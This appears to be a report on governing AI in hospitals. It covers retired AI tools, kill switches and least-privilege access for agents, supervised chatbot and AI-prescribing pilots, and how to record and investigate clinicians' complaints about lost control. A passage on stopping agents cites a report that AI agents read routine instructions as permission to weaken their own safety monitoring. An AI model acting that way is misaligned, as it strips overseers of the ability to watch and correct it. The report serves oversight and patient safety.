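*The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, describes several AI products that hospitals gave up. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual navigator that advised patients where to seek care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options existed. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complicated than the vendor had said. City of Hope, a cancer centre in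 California, stopped using commercial documentation software over security and privacy concerns and built its own.

These were planned withdrawals, as was UC Davis's decision not to keep the BioButton sensor. They show that hospitals can end a contract or abandon a pilot, which is much easier than stopping a system mid-shift when staff depend on it. The executives who described them also had an incentive to choose examples that reflected well on their judgement.

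Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had a problem closer to loss of control when the opt-out on its service desk chatbot failed. The chief information officer said this happened because the hospital had not set up the right procedures around the tool, which it has since relaunched. The fault is an annoyance at a service desk, but it could delay urgent care in an agent that advised patients about symptoms.

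### What changes with AI agents

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. WellSpan Health's telephone agent, ANNA, handles more than 140,000 calls a month, or about 190 an hour if spread evenly, so a fault that went unnoticed for three hours could affect nearly 600 calls. WellSpan limits ANNA to contacting patients about overdue care and monitoring their safety. WellSpan's chief operating officer told the American Hospital Association conference that human staff review the cases before the agent gets more autonomy.

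If a hospital limits what an AI agent can do, the agent can do less damage when staff are late to stop it. Security specialists call this least privilege, which means giving software only the access its task requires. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an access standard, SMART on FHIR, that lets a hospital restrict an agent to certain kinds of data, for certain patients, during a set session. For example, the hospital can let an agent that prepares insurance requests read diagnoses but not change the medication list. Many vendors ask for broad access because it makes installation simpler, so the hospital has to negotiate narrower terms when it buys the product.

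UCHealth in Colorado uses AI agents for administrative documents, patient flow, billing and scheduling. In *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), an article from Becker's Hospital Review, its chief medical and innovation officer, Richard Zane, listed the controls on these agents: full audit logs, live performance dashboards, strict permissions, no access to ordering and an immediate kill switch. An agent can start in a "shadow-like mode" and gain autonomy once it has proved accurate. UCHealth's clinical AI may prepare an order, but a clinician has to accept it.

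These limits are sensible, but the article gives no test results for the switch and doesn't specify who may use it. Yale New Haven Health lets administrative agents act alone after they pass set benchmarks, with periodic audits. Hoag Health System in California had not deployed any agents. Its chief digital officer, Kathy Azeez-Narain, doubted that the oversight needed for full deployment was widely in place anywhere.

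A hospital has to be able to stop an AI agent from a separate system that the agent cannot change. If the hospital stops the agent by sending it an instruction, it depends on the agent to receive the instruction, interpret it correctly and comply. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

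Revoking credentials is more dependable. Each agent should have its own digital identity, so that when IT staff cancel it, the record system rejects the agent's requests whatever the agent does. If several programs share an account, cancelling it will stop them all, so staff may hesitate to do it. Some access passes also remain valid for a fixed period, perhaps an hour, after cancellation. Staff should run a drill to check when the agent's last action occurred. They should also check whether other agents are acting on its output, because a scheduling agent may keep booking appointments from a faulty referral after the referring agent has stopped.

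To repair damage caused by an AI agent, staff need a log of every action it took. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends recording which agent acted, for which patient, on what part of the record, when, and with what result. The log should also keep any value the agent replaced, so that staff can restore it.

| Completed step | How staff can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a medication list | Restore the old entry, after checking for later edits | A doctor may have prescribed from the wrong list |
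| Message to a patient | Telephone the patient and send a correction | The patient may have followed the advice |
| Request to an insurer | Withdraw it and submit a correct one | The insurer may have refused treatment |
| Prescription sent to a pharmacy | Cancel it, and call the patient if the pharmacy has dispensed it | The patient may have taken the drug |

The log cannot reverse any of the effects in the last column. The agent should need a person's approval before taking any action where a mistake would be hard to undo. The handbook recommends requiring approval for every clinical order and every change to a medication list, but leaves it optional for some low-risk insurance requests.

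### Live supervision in a clinic study

The most closely supervised use of an agent-like system with real patients took place at a primary care clinic in Boston. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. One hundred adults completed a text conversation with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of the researchers worked for Google.

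A doctor watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The seven doctors who took turns had training in when to interrupt, and the study gave them four criteria:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm, in the doctor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

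The researchers had also planned a pause after the first ten patients. They recruited nobody else until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. They then continued with the same protocol.

No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations. The supervising doctor spoke up three times to clarify or correct something, including once when AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. The absence of stops is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to test the chatbot's limits.

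The study excluded pregnant patients, people seeking help with their mental health and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. Two people with excluded concerns still began a conversation, because the reason recorded for their appointment differed from what they wanted to discuss. A hospital that relied on booking information to keep unsuitable patients away from a chatbot would face the same problem.

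Halfway through, the conversations became slow, so the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected minimal loss of performance. The paper reports no second safety pause, so the review of the first ten patients covered a different model from the one used with the last 50. Live supervision continued throughout, which reduced the risk. In a hospital without live supervision, a change of model would be a good reason to return to closer review.

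Stopping was also unusually easy in this trial because each patient already had an appointment with a doctor and would have lost little if the conversation was interrupted. However, the trial needed one doctor for every conversation. That may be reasonable for a trial, but no clinic could save doctors' time this way. The paper describes a less demanding arrangement at Alan Health, where a doctor must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes, but a patient may act on the advice before the rating arrives.

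### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah temporarily suspends some licensing rules so that companies can test AI prescribing. Doctors review the AI's prescribing less as a pilot goes on. Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, signed its terms in October 2025. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version of those terms, despite its title. A year after Doctronic signed, a Nolla Health pilot began issuing new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's review stages.

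| Pilot | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor reviews each one afterwards | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | A weekly sample |

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If an error affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 10% among the first 100 patients, 22% among 250 and 39% among 500. Early review can show that an agent is broadly competent, but most rare errors will first appear after doctors have stopped approving each prescription.

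Utah has since tightened Doctronic's terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve each move. This stops a company from using prescriptions for blood pressure tablets to qualify for looser review of antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

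The office describes stricter tests than a patient count for pilots such as Nolla's. Two doctors must independently approve each early prescription. Before doctors' review is relaxed, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and must never have missed a rule that should have blocked a prescription. Nolla's agent can prescribe only certain low-risk skin treatments, and it must refuse or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

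An individual case can go back to a doctor at any stage. Doctronic's agent must refer a patient to a doctor when it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review. The agreement also requires a log of every decision, which doctors can use to trace earlier prescriptions if they find a fault.

Utah's medical licensing board wanted the Doctronic pilot "immediately suspended", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. In a letter, the board argued that every prescription renewal calls for a fresh clinical assessment and that the state should have consulted the board first (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026).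 Doctronic replied that it was following the process as designed, with doctors overseeing every prescription in the first phase.

The state declined to end the pilot. A doctor was still reviewing each decision at that point, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, so the immediate danger was limited. The board's objection is stronger for the later stages. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, criticised pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the state office about new proposals.

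In this dispute, the board could object, but only the state office or Doctronic could end the agreement, and either could do so at any time without giving a reason. Ending the agreement removes the company's protection from enforcement but does not disconnect the software. The state therefore depends on the company to switch the agent off, and the company faces penalties if it does not.

Nolla's type of pilot has a faster trigger for a pause. A company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and a doctor must then review every prescription again. It is unclear from the published description whether this pause starts with the event or with the report. A busy agent could issue many prescriptions in the hours between, so the company should pause unreviewed prescribing before it reports. It also has to keep enough doctors available to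 resume full review, even after months of checking only a sample.

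## How to record a complaint about reduced control

Hospitals often depend on clinicians to report that they cannot refuse or correct an AI system. Hospitals' existing forms for reporting safety events are mainly about harm to patients, but a loss of control may not have harmed anyone.

### Why safety reports miss these complaints

Even ordinary software problems often go unreported. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues surveyed 1,933 Swiss physicians about their electronic record systems (*Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, 2026). Of these, 398 said that in the previous four weeks they had seen an incident that put a patient's safety at risk. About half of these incidents (49.7%) never reached the reporting system, the IT department or the vendor, and 17.6% of the physicians told nobody. Fewer than one in ten invited physicians completed the survey, which covered record systems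 in general, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI.

Staff may not think a harmless problem is worth reporting. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of triage software that doctors find useless. They may ignore it rather than report it, because people do not usually regard poor usability as reportable. A nurse who works around a locked score every night may reason the same way.

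Incident categories can leave out complaints about reduced control. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) lists four types of AI incident: potential harm to a patient, a privacy breach, a cybersecurity incident, and a policy violation or misuse by staff. If an AI agent sends a correct message without the doctor's knowledge, the event fits none of these types. The guide advises staff to file a report when in doubt, but only for events in which an alert may have contributed to harm.

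Staff also may not know that AI was involved. Schwappach and colleagues note that people tend to file a drug error caused by a confusing screen as a medication problem. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely see the AI tools a hospital uses, as Joyce and colleagues point out. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre at the MedStar Health system, described simulations in which physicians used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it and so could not have reported it.

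Some unions have begun tracking AI themselves. The California Nurses Association told The Markup that Kaiser does not always give the notice of new technology that its contract requires, so the union asks members to report any new tools they come across. Kaiser declined to give the reporters a list of its AI systems.

A report can also go to the wrong person. A complaint that a score has left the ward short of nurses looks like a staffing matter. In KHI's scheme, misuse by staff goes to the compliance officer, so a nurse who reports that she departed from a protocol could be investigated herself. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* found that the people who process reports are often unit managers with many other duties. If the complaint is about a rule that the manager enforces, someone else should handle it.

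Nurses also have more general reasons for not reporting. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* lists workload, limited feedback and a culture of blame. A longer form would add to the workload, so any new questions have to be quick to answer.

### Duke Health's reporting system

Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has added AI to its existing safety reporting instead of building a separate system. Joyce and colleagues describe how it works:

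1. A person filing an ordinary safety report can flag that AI was involved.
2. A clinician who reviews AI events and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, the two people accountable for it.
3. The clinical reviewer records the details, severity, root cause and remedy, along with the potential for harm if none occurred.
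4. Staff pass high-severity events to the leaders of AI governance when necessary.

A separate repository holds concerns that are not safety events, such as problems with usability, fairness or workflow. Dashboards show leaders the trends in both kinds of report, broken down by severity, AI tool and location. The dashboards normalise the counts, which generally means dividing them by a measure of use. For example, if staff file 12 complaints about a sepsis alert that produced 60,000 outputs, the rate is 0.2 per 1,000 outputs. If they file six about a discharge tool that produced 2,000, the rate is 3 per 1,000, which is 15 times as high despite half as many complaints.

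Duke has published no results showing that the system finds more faults or prevents harm. Nicoleta Economou, who co-wrote the white paper and directs Duke's AI evaluation and governance programme, said in March 2026 at the event that Healthcare Innovation covered that Duke was still "introducing" the flag and that the governance team managed more than 100 algorithms. An increase in reports after the flag is introduced would not necessarily mean that the tools had become worse. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* cites research from other safety-critical fields in which the number of recorded incidents depended partly on whether staff had a confidential or non-punitive way to report.

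MedStar's reporting system also lets staff indicate a possible AI problem, but Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. A hospital could reduce the problem by adding "not sure" to the form and having the governance team check which tools were running at that time and place. It could also ask about software in general. One optional improvement activity in Medicare's payment scheme for clinicians is adding a field for AI events and near misses to safety reports. According to MDinteractive's *Patient Safety in Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the activity covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, so a nurse doesn't need to know whether an alert uses machine learning.

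Duke's separate repository creates a risk that complaints about control will be treated as minor. A locked score that has harmed nobody could easily be filed there as a workflow problem, alongside requests for a clearer font. Each entry therefore needs a severity rating, and someone must be able to move it into the safety system.

### What the form should ask

In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) propose a list of facts to record in AI incident reports, including the product and version, the data it received, its output, the user's response and what happened next. They have not tested the list in practice. A complaint about control also has to show what the clinician tried to do and what stopped her.

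| Field | What to enter | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Date, time, ward and patient's record number | To find the matching entries in the logs |
| System and version | The name on the screen; technical staff add the version | The vendor may since have changed the model |
| Output shown | The exact score, alert or action, and any data displayed with it | The next update may replace it |
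| Clinician's judgement | What she thought was right, and what she saw or knew | To let a reviewer assess the disagreement |
| What she tried | Each attempt to refuse, correct or stop the output, with times | To distinguish a missing control from one she could not find |
| What blocked her | A locked field, a rule, a person or lack of time | To identify the condition of control that failed |
| What happened to the patient | Treatment, delay and harm, or "no harm known" | To judge the severity |
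| Whom she told | Names or roles, with times | To show when the hospital knew |
| Logs to preserve | Inputs, outputs, attempted edits, messages and calls | Systems may delete them automatically |

A complaint form needs separate fields for the system's output, the clinician's response and the effect on the patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits. Sixty-seven of those recommendations appeared in the final notes and the other 48 did not. A form with a single box for "what happened" might not distinguish the two groups, although only the first is evidence that harmful recommendations got past clinicians.

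The clinician should be able to describe what she saw in a few minutes and leave the technical fields to the tool's technical owner, who adds the version and secures the logs the same day. The hospital should give staff an approved way to capture the screen, so that nobody has to photograph a patient's record with a personal phone. Schwappach and colleagues report that some vendors' contracts restrict clinicians from sharing screenshots of safety problems. A hospital should remove any such restriction before it buys the software.

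### Classifying the complaint

The person who receives the complaint should give it two labels. The first records which of the five conditions of control failed (information, ability, authority, means or effect), and more than one may apply. The second records severity, which should cover both the harm so far and the worst harm that could plausibly follow if nothing changes. With only one label, a hospital would tend to give every harmless event the lowest priority.

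The response times in these examples are suggestions.

| Complaint | Failed condition | Harm so far | Plausible harm if it continues | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse cannot correct a deterioration score, and the rapid response team relies on it | Means, effect | None | Death | Same shift |
| An agent sends patients correct messages without their doctor's knowledge | Information | None | Serious, if a later message is wrong | Same day |
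| A manager lowers a nurse's score for overriding an alert | Authority | None | Serious, if staff stop overriding wrong alerts | Within two days, by someone other than that manager |
| A nurse cannot edit a pain score that nobody uses | Means | None | Negligible | Monthly review |

None of the four has harmed a patient, but one needs action before the shift ends. Urgency also depends on how many patients a fault could affect. A fault in shared software can affect every patient whose care depends on it.

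Existing safety-reporting categories can cover these complaints. The Common Formats, AHRQ's standard definitions for safety reports, include "unsafe conditions", circumstances that make a safety event more likely. A locked score can qualify before it has affected anyone. If the score delays a patient's care, the delay is an "incident" even if it does no harm, because it reached the patient.

### A worked case

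Suppose that a man with pneumonia is receiving 60% oxygen from a machine that the hospital has just bought. The software that scores his risk of getting worse does not recognise the machine and assumes he is breathing ordinary air, so it gives him a low score. His nurse can see that he is struggling, but she cannot correct the entry. At the end of a long night she writes:

> Score wrong again, can't change it. Rapid response wouldn't come. We need more staff.

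All of this may be true, but a manager could reasonably file it under staffing. It does not identify the patient or the time, so nobody can find the log, and "wrong" does not explain what she saw. The hospital should still accept the complaint and telephone her for the details, since a rejected form may be the last one she fills in. A good entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 12 May, 02:10, Ward 6, patient record 4471 |
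| System and version | Deterioration score on the patient's chart. Added by technical owner: version 4.2 |
| Output shown | Score 3, "low risk". Oxygen listed as "room air" |
| Clinician's judgement | High risk. He is on 60% oxygen, up from 40% at midnight, and breathing 28 times a minute |
| What she tried | 02:14, tried to change "room air". 02:20, called the rapid response team. 02:25, called the doctor on duty |
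| What blocked her | The oxygen field was locked. The team said it comes only for a score of 7 or more |
| What happened to the patient | Doctor arrived at 02:55 and started continuous monitoring. No harm known at 08:00 |
| Whom she told | Nurse in charge at 02:30, duty manager at 03:05 |
| Logs to preserve | Score and its inputs from midnight, attempted edit at 02:14, oxygen machine's data, call at 02:20 |

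The means condition failed because the nurse could not correct the oxygen entry, and the effect condition failed because the team followed the score even after she had told them it was wrong. Unlocking the field would solve only the first problem, since the next wrong score might have a different cause and the team might still follow it.

The case belongs in the most urgent group. The man came to no harm, but he waited 35 minutes for a doctor after the rapid response team refused to come, and the same could happen to any other patient using one of the new machines. The duty manager can tell the team to accept nurses' calls whatever the score without first knowing why the software misread the oxygen.

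In her account, the nurse describes what she observed without guessing at the cause. If she had blamed the vendor's latest update, investigators might have started in the wrong place.

### Who may see override data

Investigators need to know who overrode the software's output and when. Without a name, they cannot ask the nurse what she saw at the bedside, which may be the only evidence that the software was wrong. The same records would also let a manager rank nurses by how often they disagree with the software.

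Such a ranking would be misleading as well as unwelcome. Suppose two nurses each override every wrong alert and no others. If 40% of alerts are wrong on the first nurse's ward and 10% on the second's, the first will have four times the override rate of the second, although their judgement is equally good.

Staff have some grounds for concern. A Kaiser nurse has described colleagues being marked down for going against software. The Minnesota Nurses Association (MNA, 2025) told state legislators that AI could flag employees who frequently report safety violations. Walker, in *Digital Defense Toolkit*, warns that nurses could lose privacy and autonomy and get nothing in return unless someone gives enforceable guarantees about how data on individual nurses is used. The MNA and Walker are warning about what could happen, but a nurse who believes them may not report a problem at all.

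Hospitals have four main ways to protect the data.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Managers looking up individuals in the logs | A person with access may pass on a name |
| Removal of names | Ranking of individuals | The ward and time may still identify a nurse |
| Legal privilege | Use of protected safety files in lawsuits | Original records, and clinicians who need the files themselves |
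| Ban on use in appraisal | Discipline or lower scores based on overrides | A manager may ignore the ban or use a loophole |

**Restricted access** is the easiest to introduce. The hospital can limit named records to the people reviewing a case and log every time someone opens them. Everyone else should see only totals by alert and ward. KHI recommends that the chief medical officer review patterns of overrides and that clinicians be able to override any alert without penalty. Totals are enough to show that a threshold needs changing, and a chief medical officer who has a say in doctors' appraisals should not see the names.

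**Removing names** works best for reports that leave the hospital. Guidance from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI recommends confidential, de-identified reports to independent bodies. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen note in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that this guidance was not yet part of the accreditation requirements. Inside the hospital, the time of an override may identify the only nurse on duty, even without a name. If the hospital replaced each name with a code and the safety office kept the key, investigators could still contact the nurse when necessary.

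**Legal privilege** in the US comes from the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send safety information to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses it. The U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* shield qualifying "patient safety work product" from most subpoenas and from discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. HHS, the federal health department, can fine anyone who discloses it improperly. But the U.S. Code's *Definitions* exclude medical records and information that exists separately from the hospital's system for evaluating safety. An override log the software keeps as part of routine care may not qualify, even if the safety team's analysis of it does.

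The privilege can also work against clinicians. In *In re Baycare Medical Group Inc*, a doctor, Tara Loux, had sued her former employers for discrimination, and a lower court had ordered them to hand over quality files and referral logs. A federal appeals court sided with the employers, who argued that the files were privileged. A nurse who says her hospital punished her for overriding an AI system could face the same obstacle. The hospital should therefore keep the facts of a complaint in an ordinary record that she can obtain, and use the protected system only for later analysis. Its lawyers need to set up these separate records before the first complaint arrives.

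The same law (U.S. Code, 2010) bars a provider from dismissing someone or refusing them a promotion because they reported information in good faith to a patient safety organisation, or to the provider with the intention that it go to one. The form should include a box stating that intention. The rule protects reporting, so a nurse who overrides an alert and files no report cannot rely on it.

**A ban on use in appraisal** addresses the fear most directly, but the wording matters. NEA, a US teachers' union, quotes a 2025 contract in St. Paul, Minnesota, that forbids discipline or an adverse evaluation "solely on the basis of AI-generated data". *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), from the public employees' union AFSCME, similarly suggests that automated inferences need to be independently verified and should not be the only basis for discipline. Under either rule,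 a manager could still cite a nurse's override rate alongside one critical remark from a colleague.

A duty to tell staff about monitoring is weaker still. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) reproduces a 2025 agreement between Kaiser and an alliance of unions representing about 62,000 employees. Kaiser must inform the union of new AI that it will use to monitor productivity or performance, but the clause does not restrict what managers may do with the results.

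It is probably best to restrict access and completely ban the use of override rates or complaint counts to appraise, rank or discipline staff. Codes and privilege can further protect analysis and outside reports. The strongest objection to a complete ban is that it could shield a clinician who repeatedly dismisses correct warnings. If investigators find such a pattern, they should be able to refer the clinician for an ordinary competence review. That review would have to be based on the patients' records and the clinician's own explanation, not on the override rate.

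## How to investigate a complaint and respond

A hospital that receives a complaint about reduced control has to make the patient safe at once, which may mean changing the software or its settings. It also has to find out what happened, which requires the software and settings as they were when the problem occurred.

### Steps and time limits

The table gives an order of work for the most urgent complaints, where the fault could kill or seriously injure someone if it continues.

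| Step | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the patient | Nurse in charge and doctor on duty | At once |
| Decide whether to pause the system | Duty manager | 1 hour |
| Copy the logs and settings | Technical owner | Same day |
| Tell the vendor | Technical owner | 24 hours |
| Appoint an independent reviewer | Patient safety office | 2 working days |
| Reconstruct events | Reviewer | 5 working days |
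| Find the cause | Reviewer | 15 working days |
| Correct it | Tool's clinical owner | 30 days, with temporary protection from the first day |
| Answer the clinician | Reviewer | Acknowledgement the next working day, findings within 20 working days |
| Check the correction | Reviewer | 30 and 90 days after the change |

The time limit for telling the vendor comes from published guidance, and the other limits are suggestions. EU law requires organisations that use high-risk AI to inform the provider of a serious incident "immediately", which draft EU guidance interprets as within 24 hours, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports. Joyce and colleagues give no number of days for Duke's reviews and say only that staff escalate high-severity events "in a timely fashion". The limits can be longer for less urgent complaints, except the limit for copying the logs.

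The hospital can protect the patient without assuming that the clinician who complained is right. A second clinician should examine the patient and decide on treatment without relying on the disputed output. The duty manager then applies the hospital's rules for pausing the AI system.

The technical owner should copy the software's inputs, outputs, version and thresholds, along with the protocol in force and the staff rota. A technician who unlocks a field before copying its settings may fix the problem but destroy the only proof of it. Under the EU's AI Act, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Pausing a system usually preserves the evidence, but installing a vendor's patch may not, so the hospital should ask the vendor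 to keep a copy of the old version.

The reviewer must not belong to the team that introduced the tool. At Duke, the tool's clinical and model owners help search for the cause, which makes sense because they know how the tool works. But people who chose a tool may be quick to blame its user, so they should give evidence and check the facts, and the reviewer should write the findings. The same applies to the vendor and to a manager who enforces the rule the clinician is complaining about. A small hospital with no independent expert could exchange reviewers with a neighbouring one.

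The reviewer should interview the clinician before showing her the logs, because reading them may change what she remembers. The reviewer should then build a single timeline, checking the clock on each system. If a pump's clock runs six minutes fast, an alarm that prompted a nurse's call may appear to have come after the call. If the logs no longer exist, the reviewer should record the complaint as unproven, but should not conclude from their absence that the clinician was mistaken.

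### Matching the remedy to the cause

The condition of control that failed determines what the hospital has to change.

| What failed | Typical evidence | Remedy | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The software used data that staff could not see, or acted without telling them | Show the data and when staff or machines recorded it; notify staff of each action | Telling staff to be more careful |
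| Ability: time | Checking an output takes longer than staff have | Fewer alerts, more staff or a later deadline | Another training course |
| Ability: skill | Colleagues with enough time and the same screen judge it correctly | Training, and practice with the software off | A more detailed screen |
| Authority | The button worked, but a rule or a supervisor forbade its use | Change the rule, or correct the supervisor | A larger button |
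| Means | The log shows a failed attempt to edit or cancel | Unlock the function, or provide another way round it | A policy that permits disagreement |
| Effect | The software stored the refusal, but the next step went ahead | Make every program and team that uses the output act on the refusal | Unlocking the score |

A clinician may make a wrong decision because she lacks skill or because she lacks information, and the two causes are easy to confuse. The reviewer can tell them apart by showing several of the clinician's colleagues the screen she saw. If most of them make the same mistake, retraining her will not prevent it from happening again.

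A complaint can have more than one cause, and the order of the repairs may matter.

### A case in which the software was right

Suppose a hospital's prescribing software checks opioid doses against each patient's kidney function and blocks any dose that is too high until a pharmacist approves it. One night a doctor orders 10 mg of morphine by mouth every four hours for a woman who had a hip operation the day before, and the software blocks the order. The doctor believes the patient's kidneys are healthy, but she cannot reach the pharmacist, and the patient waits 75 minutes for pain relief. The doctor complains that the software displayed no reason for the block and that nobody was available to overrule it.

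The duty manager leaves the block running because it may be protecting other patients. For now, if the pharmacist has not answered within ten minutes, a senior doctor in the building will take the call and check the latest blood results before releasing any order.

The reviewer, a pharmacist who had no part in introducing the software, puts together this timeline:

| Time | What the software had or did | What the doctor saw or did |
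|---|---|---|
| 07:30 | Received a normal kidney result | Read it when her shift began that evening |
| 21:40 | Received a new result showing that kidney function had fallen by two-thirds | Did not see it, because it went to a results page she had no reason to open |
| 22:05 | Blocked the morphine | Read "Dose exceeds limit for this patient" |
| 22:08 | Kept the block in place | Called the pharmacist, who was busy at another site; called again at 22:25 |
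| 23:10 | Kept the block in place | Reached the pharmacist, who had seen the new result and suggested a small dose of a different opioid |
| 23:20 | Accepted the new order | Gave the patient the drug |

The kidneys clear the active substances that the body makes from morphine. In this patient, those substances could have built up over repeated doses and slowed her breathing.

The reviewer then asks eight doctors what they would have prescribed, without telling them what happened. Four see the full record, and all choose a lower dose or a different drug. The other four see only what was on the doctor's screen, and three order the same morphine. The software was therefore right and the doctor wrong, but most of her colleagues would have made the same mistake with the same information.

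Her complaint is still justified. The information condition failed because the message did not show the new result. The means condition failed because for 65 minutes she had no way to get an exception or even advice.

The hospital should first change the block message to show the latest kidney result, its time and a dose the software would accept. With that message, the doctor would probably have corrected the order within a minute. The hospital should also keep the senior doctor as a permanent backup. If the hospital's only change were to let doctors release the block themselves, such cases would become more dangerous, because this doctor would have used that power to give an unsafe dose.

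To check the correction, technical staff enter an order for a dummy patient and confirm that the new message appears. The reviewer then counts how many night-time blocks get an answer within ten minutes. Even if the first 20 are all answered in time, the true rate of late answers could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 timely answers in a row. The reviewer should also examine the orders that senior doctors release, in case they have begun to approve every request.

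### Answering the doctor

The hospital could truthfully reply, "The alert was correct. Please consult the dosing guideline." The doctor would learn that reporting a problem earns a reprimand, and the reply would ignore the 65 minutes without a pharmacist. A reply that only thanked her would be no better, because she might order the same dose again. She needs to hear both findings:

> Thank you for reporting the blocked morphine order on 3 June. You were right that the message did not explain the block, and that you could not reach a pharmacist for 65 minutes. The block was correct. A blood test at 21:40 showed that the patient's kidney function had fallen sharply, and repeated doses of morphine could have slowed her breathing. Your screen did not show that result, and three of four colleagues who saw the same screen chose the same dose. From 1 July the message will show the latest kidney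 result and its time. A senior doctor now takes the call if the pharmacist does not answer within ten minutes. We will not use your report in your appraisal.

The reviewer should talk to her before sending the letter and ask whether the account is accurate and whether the new message would have helped that night. If she disputes the findings, someone else should review them. If she agrees, the hospital can also tell other staff what changed because of the report, without naming her. Nurses have said they don't report problems partly because they get little feedback, and seeing a result may persuade more people to report than a poster encouraging them to speak up.

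### Telling the patient

The patient spent more than an hour in pain, so a doctor should explain the delay and apologise the next day, without waiting for the review. The doctor should describe only what the staff know by then, which is that the software blocked the first prescription and the hospital took too long to find an alternative. On the night, the prescribing doctor thought the software was wrong. If she had told the patient so, the hospital would later have had to withdraw the explanation. After the review, someone should tell the patient about the blood test and the changes.

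The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends notifying patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care. This advice covers the use of AI in general and does not specify what to tell a patient after something has gone wrong. A patient who already knows that software checks her prescriptions will find it easier to follow an explanation of what went wrong.

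If the hospital finds other patients whom the same fault affected, it should tell them as well, even if none of them complained.

### What the vendor has to do

In the US, the vendor's legal duties depend on whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the manufacturer must keep a file of complaints and evaluate each one to see whether it has to report the event. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in such things as a device's reliability, safety or performance. A nurse's call to the vendor's helpline about a locked field could therefore count.

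Many tools for administration and documentation are outside the FDA's authority, as Joyce and colleagues note, and the hospital then has to rely on its contract. They recommend a defined process for reporting safety concerns and investigating them jointly, and want vendors to highlight version changes that may affect safety. A hospital could go further and require the vendor to:

- acknowledge a safety complaint within one working day
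- preserve its own logs and the software version in use
- give both to the hospital's reviewer
- warn other hospitals that run the same version

Vendors may resist the last of these for commercial reasons, but it could protect the most patients, because the same fault may exist wherever that version runs.

### Reporting outside the hospital in the US

Federal rules on medical devices, known as 21 CFR Part 803, set these deadlines:

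| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Hospital | A summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
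| Manufacturer | An event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 work days |

The same duties apply to nursing homes and outpatient surgery centres, but not to doctors' offices.

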